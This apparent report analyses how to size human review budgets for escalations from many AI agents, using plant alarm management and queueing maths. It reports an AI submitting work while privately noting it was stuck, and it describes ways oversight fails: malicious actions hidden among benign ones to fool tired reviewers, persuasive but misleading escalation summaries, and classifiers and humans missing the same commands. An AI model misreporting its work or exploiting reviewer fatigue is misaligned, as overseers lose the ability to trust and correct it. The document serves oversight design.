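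An average of six minutes could come from 60% of decisions taking two minutes, 30% taking eight and 10% taking 24. The longest decisions are then a tenth of the requests but take 40% of the time. If better permissions remove all the two-minute requests, the average rises to 12 minutes and the limit drops from three requests an hour to 1.5. Yet the reviewer's load falls from 18 minutes an hour to 14.4. Keeping the old limit of three would overload the reviewer, and a manager who watched only the average time per decision would think that things had got worse.

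A budget in minutes avoids this confusion. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, caps the total time reviewers spend in each period, for instance at 100 hours a week for a whole institution. That allows 1,000 decisions at six minutes each, or 500 at 12 minutes each. A limit on the number of decisions is easier to build into software, so a company might set the budget in minutes and recalculate that limit whenever the mix of requests changes.

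*Queue & AI* (2026) models office work with essentially the same arithmetic. It multiplies the rate at which tasks arrive by the human time each one needs, then divides by the reviewing time available. The model also includes work that comes back because a reviewer missed an error. Suppose a reviewer cuts each check from six minutes to three, and as a result one request in ten needs a 40-minute repair. The average time per request is then 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 7 minutes, so hurrying takes more time than it saves.

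### Why the budget belongs to the reviewer

If 20 agents share the reviewer's limit of three escalations an hour, each can escalate 0.15 times an hour on average, or once every 6 hours 40 minutes. If the company adds another 20 agents, the interval doubles to 13 hours 20 minutes, even though nothing about the original agents has changed.

A limit on each agent would not control the reviewer's total load. If 20 agents may each ask one question an hour, together they can send 20 requests an hour, which would take two hours to answer. Plants count alarms per operator position for the same reason. Equal shares would also be wasteful, because an agent with a routine job may need no answers all week while another needs five in a morning. The 6 hours 40 minutes is useful for judging whether the plan is realistic, but it makes a poor rule for any single agent.

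Zhang and colleagues limit how many questions an agent can ask per task, and call this limit an interruption budget. They measure the demand on the user's attention by counting one unit for each question, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. Without a limit, agents asked simulated customers an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the score they achieved with unlimited questions.

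Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users much less than enforcing a limit did. On the study's 100-point scale, the average burden fell from 29.5 to 24.9 with the instruction and to 13.7 with the limit. Agents also did somewhat worse work when they asked fewer questions. The average task score fell from 49.4 to 47.0 with the instruction and to 44.7 with the limit. An extra check that blocked questions the user had already answered reduced the burden by a further 13%, with little loss in task score.

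These results suggest that agents can do without many of their questions, but they don't show how many a reviewer can handle. If 20 agents each finish one task an hour and ask one question per task, they meet the strictest limit in the study and still exceed the reviewer's budget nearly sevenfold. Zhang and colleagues also exempt confirmations that company policy requires, but a reviewer's budget has to include them because they take as long to answer as any other question.

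*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to the plant approach. It recommends a maximum sustainable review load "per reviewer, per risk tier, per time period". Separate limits for each risk tier are sensible because a batch of small purchases could otherwise use up the time a reviewer needs for the faulty release.

A reviewer can also go over budget because agents get faster. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates mixed teams and generates escalations in proportion to the work agents complete. If 20 agents each finish one item an hour and one item in ten needs a human, the reviewer receives two requests an hour. If the agents double their speed, the reviewer receives four and is over budget, even though the agents are no more likely to ask about any given item. The simulation also raises the escalation rate as neglected problems build up in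 the code, so a team that falls behind gets more questions.

### Peaks and waiting times

An average of three requests an hour can hide an hour of overload, as monthly averages did at Toledo. Suppose a shared service fails at 10:00 and all 20 agents ask the reviewer what to do. If no other requests arrive that day, the average over eight hours is 2.5 an hour, which is within budget. But answering them all takes two hours even if the reviewer drops all other work, so the last agent waits until noon.

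A peak limit can be based on how long a request may wait. If every answer is due within half an hour, a reviewer who takes six minutes per decision can make at most 30 / 6 = 5 decisions in time, so the limit is five requests in any half-hour. If requests arrive independently at an average of three an hour, they would exceed this limit in about one half-hour in 224, or once every 14 working days. Peaks this frequent are worth planning for, whereas the chance floods calculated earlier for plants would almost never happen. Agents that share software, suppliers or instructions will produce peaks more often, because one fault affects many of them.

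Waiting times also grow well before the reviewer runs out of time. *SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, treats escalations as a queue and gives the average wait as

*W* = *P* / (*c*μ − λ)

where *P* is the chance that a new request has to wait, *c* is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of decisions each can make in an hour, and λ is the number of requests that arrive in an hour. With one reviewer, *P* equals the share of time the reviewer is busy. At three requests an hour and six minutes each, the wait is 0.3 / (10 − 3) = 0.043 hours, or 2.6 minutes.

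The example in *SARC* is a purchasing agent that needs a manager's decision on any order of €50,000 or more within 600 seconds. Under the same assumptions, many answers would come too late:

| Requests per hour | Share of time used | Average wait before the reviewer starts | Answers that take more than ten minutes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 2.6 minutes | 31% |
| 6 | 60% | 9 minutes | 51% |
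| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 85% |

In the model, the reviewer turns to escalations immediately, and most decisions are short but a few are long. About 19% of decisions would take more than ten minutes even with no queue. A reviewer who answers escalations only in a fixed block each hour would take longer to respond. For urgent requests, the reviewer may therefore need to spend a much smaller share of their time on escalations than they could sustain, or the company may need a second reviewer.

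*SARC* concludes that the rule for when an agent escalates and the staffing to handle those escalations should be set together. An engineer who lowers the purchase threshold from €50,000 to €20,000 also changes how many managers the company needs on duty, perhaps without noticing.

### How often deployed agents ask

Calculating the budget requires the number of escalations per reviewer per hour, which companies rarely publish. The available figures are per turn, session or chat.

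In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. At that rate, 20 agents each taking ten turns an hour would ask about six questions an hour, twice the example budget. Users also interrupted or corrected the agent after 50.2% of their prompts. These exchanges aren't escalations, because the users started them, but they take up the same person's time. A manager who sets aside 30% of a reviewer's time for escalations should check that corrections don't already fill the other 70%.

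Anthropic's study of Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that human interventions among the company's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. People also change their settings, so the drop in interventions doesn't necessarily mean the agent needed less help. The Decoder reports from the same study that new users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom.

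Software that screens requests can lower the count much further. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two figures aren't comparable, since a chat can contain many actions and a blocked action doesn't always interrupt anyone.

Self-driving cars provide rare data on a shared pool of reviewers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 people were on duty at any time to advise a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. With over 400,000 rides a week, the average ride could receive at most two minutes of staff time. The actual amount is unknown. When a US senator asked seven companies how often their cars need human help, all seven refused to answer, according to the Office of Senator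 Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Advice that arrives in time can also be wrong. The same report describes a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote adviser gave it incorrect information.

### What happens when review load doubles

The best evidence on review load comes from software companies, where a developer proposes a change as a pull request and a colleague usually checks it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their initial number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

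| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handle extra load by checking less. But the company also deliberately moved work to automated reviewers, which may have made some of the comments that people would otherwise have written.

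The lighter checking did no visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so many of the missing reviews may have been unnecessary. He et al. caution that reversals don't capture every defect or show when code becomes harder to maintain. Plants face the same difficulty with alarms that guard against rare accidents.

Other studies find that review is falling behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code.

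AI-assisted review doesn't clearly solve the problem of volume. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that it does, but interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they have too much to check, which could hide a real benefit in the survey results.

None of these studies measured the minutes of attention that a decision takes. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than comparable changes by the same developer, but this is elapsed time, and most of it may be waiting. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up software, accepted changes took a median of 1.2 hours to close and rejected ones 24.3 hours. But 37% of the rejections came within a day and without any human comment, and some later ones came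 from a rule that closes inactive requests. A change that stays open for a day might have had two minutes of attention or none, so putting 24 hours into the budget formula would give a meaningless answer.

### Whether reviewers catch the dangerous request

A budget is worthwhile only if the reviewer uses the time to make real decisions. Reviewers often failed to do so in a test of Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask the user to approve individual commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

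These testers failed 86% of the time, whereas safety engineers typically assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail 10% of the time. Part of the gap may be because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But those reasons alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

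The decline over a session supports limiting the number of prompts, but the low detection rate at the start matters more. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six, so showing them fewer of the same prompts would still have given weak protection. The type of question probably makes a large difference. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. A plan gives the user a real choice, unlike most permission prompts. However, people also reject plans for reasons of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

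*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how reviewer fatigue affects safety. It assumes a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests and a test set of 125 actions, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real reviewers of agents' actions. Evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that reliability does fall as requests increase, but that it starts far below 100%.

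### Measuring the minutes

No one has published a figure for minutes per decision, so a company has to time its own reviewers, and many aren't ready to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of the developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), which draws on research into alarm fatigue, proposes detecting when people are overloaded through the software they already work in.

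Review time alone can mislead, because a reviewer who approves every request in ten seconds would appear able to handle 108 an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends adding known errors to the requests and recording both how many the reviewers catch and how long they spend on each request. If reviewers who take two minutes catch half of the planted errors and those who take six catch nine in ten, the formula should use six minutes, even if most reviewers would rather finish in two.

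## What AI agents should do when escalations exceed the budget

Alarm targets measure how well engineers have designed an alarm system. When an operator gets too many alarms, engineers look for the cause. The standards contain no rule that lets a plant silence a valid alarm because the operator has already had ten. A company could likewise treat its escalation budget as a design target that shows when something needs fixing, or it could enforce the budget as a hard cap, with software that blocks every request after the third in an hour.

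### Caps and design targets

During alarm floods, plants hide alarms based on the state of the plant, not on the number of alarms. When a plant misses an alarm target, VanCamp advises managers to ask what is causing the excess and what to do about it. ISA describes the aim as the right number of alarms for the circumstances, with no fixed figure.

The best argument for a cap is that it works immediately. Rewriting an agent's permissions may take weeks, while a reviewer with 50 requests this afternoon will soon start approving them without reading them. A cap also forces agents to choose which questions to ask, because an agent with unlimited questions loses nothing by asking a poor one. Zhang and colleagues found that an enforced limit reduced the burden on users far more than an instruction to ask sparingly.

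Fewer requests also make one kind of attack harder. Turan simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action among harmless ones so that a tired reviewer approves it. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, no attack succeeded with fewer than about 100. These figures depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue. They support requiring a higher risk score for escalation rather than capping the number of requests, because the software escalated less by using a higher score.

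The main argument against a cap is that it limits the number of requests regardless of their urgency. If 20 requests arrive in random order, one is urgent, and only the first three get through, the cap blocks the urgent one 85% of the time. Agents can't prevent this by choosing carefully what to escalate, because each one has information only about its own work.

A cap also hides how many questions the agents have. The log would never show more than three requests an hour, so a manager would think the reviewer's workload was within budget and see no reason to fix a rule or add staff.

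Some companies adjust the threshold for escalating instead. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. The most serious requests still reach a human, but the same action may get a human check on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

A design target is therefore a better default than a cap. A cap works for questions where a wrong guess is easy to undo, such as how to lay out a report, as long as urgent requests bypass the cap and the software records any requests the cap blocks.

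### Twenty agents and one broken service

In the earlier example, a shared service fails at 10:00 and 20 agents ask the same reviewer what to do. At six minutes each, the answers take two hours of full-time work. The company has four basic options:

| Response | Reviewer's time | When agents get an answer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all 20 requests | 120 minutes | Between 10:06 and 12:00 | An unrelated urgent request waits behind them |
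| Send three and drop 17 | 18 minutes | Three agents by 10:18, the rest never | The other 17 guess |
| Merge them into one question | Perhaps 15 minutes | All by 10:15 | One answer may not suit every agent |
| Pause the affected work | None at first | When the reviewer is free | The delay itself may do harm |

If the reviewer answers all 20 questions one at a time, the agents wait 63 minutes on average, or 21 hours in total. Merging the questions into one that takes 15 minutes to answer cuts the total to five hours.

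Dropping requests can take more time than it saves. The reviewer avoids 17 × 6 = 102 minutes of questions, but if one in five of the agents' guesses is wrong and each mistake takes 40 minutes to repair, the repairs take 17 × 0.2 × 40 = 136 minutes. With these figures, dropping requests saves time only if fewer than 15% (6 / 40) of the guesses are wrong. If the agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they will probably all make the same guess, and if it is wrong, the 17 mistakes would take more than 11 hours to repair.

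Merging escalations is the closest match to plant practice. In ISA's example, when a compressor that supplies air to a dozen devices fails, the operator should see one alarm for the compressor rather than a dozen for the devices.

A request may look like the others but need a different answer. Suppose 19 agents were about to read data from the broken service, while the twentieth had just sent a payment through it and has no confirmation that it arrived. "Try again every ten minutes" is a good answer for the 19, but it could make the twentieth pay a supplier twice. The software should group requests by the failure they share, show the reviewer what each agent was doing, and keep any agent with an unfinished action out of the group.

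If a merged answer is wrong, it also misleads every agent that receives it. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. Separate answers to 20 agents would mislead two of them on average, while a merged answer would have a 10% chance of misleading all 20. The average is the same, but 20 simultaneous errors may be much harder to repair. The reviewer can spend longer on the merged question to make an error less likely, since even half an hour is 90 minutes less than separate answers would take.

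Agents should also be able to withdraw requests that no longer need an answer. If the service recovers at 10:30, a reviewer answering one request at a time will have dealt with five, and the other 15 will no longer matter. Unless the agents withdraw them, the reviewer would spend another 90 minutes on those 15.

Wang and colleagues study withdrawal in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. Each agent can ask the person, search for the answer itself or work on other parts of its task. They show that no ranking based on each request alone always gives the best order. In their example, purchase A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in old records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If only those two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If purchase C, which only the person can resolve, is also waiting, the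 person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

This is a weakness of the priority grid, which ranks each request separately. But in the example, answering A first raises the total cost by only about 4%, from 7.36 to 7.65, so a company can reasonably keep the simpler grid.

### When pausing is safe

Pausing is safe when nothing gets worse during the wait, the agent isn't holding up anyone else, and it can resume the work later. An agent that is about to delete old records meets all three conditions. An agent that finds its last release is charging customers twice does not, because the charges continue while it waits. An agent halfway through a database change can put off its own work, but it may have locked data that other people need.

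During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a spike in requests from Waymo's self-driving cars created a backlog for the people answering them. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for delayed answers.

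Waiting did harm here because the cars waited in the road. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three directly hindered emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Some of the cars also blocked each other. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, staff may have to move one car before they can free another, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

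Waymo paused its cars during the blackout by directing them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company later began an update to give the whole fleet more context about regional power cuts. This is close to merging, because a car with that information may not need to send a separate request about each junction.

Designers should therefore decide in advance where each agent can safely stop, and give it a way to get there without asking. For a car, that is a parking space. For a coding agent, it might be the last version of the software that worked. The agent that finds customers paying twice could have standing permission to restore that version and then wait for a person to decide the next step. During an overload, the company can also stop giving agents new tasks, which reduces new questions without blocking existing ones.

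### Reviewing each overload

After an overload, someone should find out which rules and agents produced the most requests. As with alarms, a few sources will probably account for most of them. ISA's technical report on monitoring presents alarm figures as a way to find improvements in every other stage of alarm management, including rationalization and detailed design. For agents, the fixes are mostly changes to their permissions or instructions.

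Suppose one rule caused 240 of a month's 600 requests, and the reviewer approved 238 of them. The rule may be unnecessary, or the reviewer may have been tired and approved almost everything. Before anyone removes the rule, a different, rested reviewer should carefully check about 20 of those approvals.

A new permission should cover only what the review has justified. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid constant prompts. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage, is safe but needs new configuration for each capability. Switching off all prompts takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's automatic mode is a compromise between the two. It uses a classifier, a program that assesses each action, and Anthropic says the mode ignores any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

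The automatic mode can also cause an overload. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. This is sensible for one agent, but if a badly written rule blocks the same step for 20 agents, they could all start asking for approval at about the same time.

The company also needs to record every request it withheld, including those that software merged, delayed, dropped or answered automatically. Each entry should show the action the agent requested, the rule used to withhold the request, what the agent did instead and the result. ISA-18.2 similarly requires a control system to list the alarms it hides.

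Requests that have waited a long time need a separate check because, like standing alarms, they may not show up in a log. A daily check of all open requests would find one that an agent sent last month and nobody answered.

### Where approval is not enough

If an error would be catastrophic, the agent should be unable to make it. The agent that deletes old order records, for example, might have no access to the backups. Like an automatic trip, this limit works even when the reviewer is busy, tired or mistaken.

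Adding a reviewer to an automated check may help less than people expect. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those, so the two together would still have missed 110, or about 10%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, so people apparently tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed.

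Claude Code has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The classifier in automatic mode is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave that mode or run the command personally. This is stricter than an approval prompt, but it still depends on the classifier recognising the action. An agent that doesn't have the password to the backup system can't delete the backups, even if the classifier approves the command.

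Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is good advice when the agent needs permission to make such changes, because a careful person may notice a problem that no rule describes. If the agent can do its job without that permission, removing it is safer than relying on a reviewer to catch bad changes.

### How agents differ from sensors

The comparison with process plants is weakest in what triggers an alert. Engineers choose the setpoint for a level alarm, record it and test it, although the sensor can still stick or drift. An AI agent has to judge for itself whether it needs help, and that judgement may be wrong.

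A simple rule for when to ask comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*. An agent should ask when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of a wrong action)

If an answer takes six minutes and repairing a mistake takes 40, the threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 6/40 = 85%. An agent that is 60% likely to be right should ask, because acting would lead to an average of 0.4 × 40 = 16 minutes of repair, which is longer than the six minutes an answer takes.

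The researchers tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. With no instructions about costs, the accuracy at which a model was as likely to act as to ask ranged from about 53% for GPT-5 mini to over 90% for several others, including the smaller GPT-5 nano. A company that switched models could therefore see its escalations rise or fall sharply without changing its rules. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases tested.

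Training on worked examples of the cost calculation made one small model almost perfect at applying the rule, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the prompt gave the model a figure for the likely accuracy of its prediction, which agents at work rarely get. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell from 100% to about 84%.

Longer tasks show larger errors of self-assessment. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to judge code changes that the same models had written for 100 software tasks:

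| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of success. If a company sent a reviewer only the changes rated below 70%, the reviewer would never see those failures. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced the share of failures rated that high to 45%. Confidence usually fell during a task, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so a drop in confidence was no better guide to which tasks would fail.

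Developers can also train an agent to ask less, perhaps without intending to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, taught a model to ask better questions by giving it 0.3 points for a useful question and taking away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Leaving aside a bonus at the end of each task, a question with probability *p* of being useful is worth asking when

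0.3*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 25%. If the penalty were 0.9, a question would have to be at least 75% likely to be useful. The developer's choice of penalty thus acts as a setpoint, but unlike an alarm's setpoint it appears in no database that the customer can inspect. A company should therefore measure escalations again after every model update, just as a plant reviews its alarms after changing the equipment.

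Scoring agents on how rarely they ask would add to the problem. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it keeps working. In one of their examples, one extra task changes the agent's best plan from searching first to asking at once, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

Finally, unlike an alarm, which reports a measurement, an escalation includes the agent's argument for a decision. An agent might write "These records are obsolete and backed up, so please approve their deletion" after checking the wrong backup. That request would look more convincing than an honest one that expressed some doubt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers using harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers'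 trust in automation.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". In the deletion example, the approval screen should show the exact command, the number of records and the date of the latest backup, all taken directly from the systems concerned. The agent's explanation can appear next to them, but the reviewer shouldn't have to rely on it.

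### Whether agents ask when they should

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents often fail to ask for missing information unless someone tells them to. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured essential facts in 300 coding and database tasks. The agents could ask for these facts, but had to notice during the work that they needed them. Four leading models passed 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. On the coding tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the removed or obscured facts.

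The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. The tasks were designed to be almost impossible to pass without asking, so the pass rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

Models also differ widely in whether they ask at all. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

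Newer models do much better when they have clear instructions to ask questions first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Each model had to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test on 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's figures were 84% and 63%.

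These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the freelance test sets aside a time for questions, whereas an agent in the middle of a long job has to notice for itself that something is missing. Nobody seems to have run the newest models on both kinds of test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models rather than the instruction. Either way, a company can move many questions to the start of a task, when the reviewer is still thinking about it and can answer several at once.

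Another approach is to limit the agent's control over when it asks for help. *CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of choosing questions for coding agents that can ask at most five. Agents that decided for themselves often failed to ask necessary questions, while a method that looked for disagreements between several draft programs asked many unnecessary ones. The paper's own method, which filters the candidate questions, best balanced these two errors with all four models tested. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) uses a learned rule to decide when an agent should seek help, and reports that the rule limits missed requests while removing many unneeded ones.

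Better judgement about when to ask also reduces the reviewer's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. At six minutes per review, the difference is almost ten hours over 1,000 tasks.

### Sampling what agents did not escalate

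*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight can be overloaded long before any visible failure, without anyone noticing. Counting escalations can't reveal the ones that agents should have sent and didn't, so someone has to check a random sample of the actions that agents took without asking. Software outside the agents should choose the sample, and the person checking should work from the records of what happened rather than the agents' summaries.

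Suppose the 20 agents take 2,000 such actions a week, and a check of 100 finds three that should have gone to the reviewer. The best estimate is 60 missed escalations a week, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 170. If the reviewer also receives 120 requests a week and all of them are necessary, the agents are escalating about two-thirds of what they should (120 / 180).

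A manager needs that figure to interpret a fall in requests. If requests drop from 120 to 80 and the estimate of missed requests stays the same or falls, the agents probably need less help. If the estimate rises from 60 to 100, the agents need as much help as before but are asking for it less often.

Sampling also takes the reviewer's time. At six minutes each, 100 checks take ten hours, and a reviewer who spends 30% of a 40-hour week on escalations has only 12 hours. Checking 20 actions a week takes two hours and reaches 100 after five weeks. The reviewer can use those hours better by checking more of the actions where a mistake would do more harm, and fewer of the rest.

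Anthropic has done something similar with real Claude Code sessions. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Another AI model graded the sessions, and they weren't a random sample, so the figures don't measure how common such actions are overall.

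Even a good sample will usually miss the rarest errors. If one action in 10,000 would cause a disaster, someone would have to check about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing one. At six minutes each, that would take 3,000 hours. Setting a limit that makes the action impossible would take far less work.
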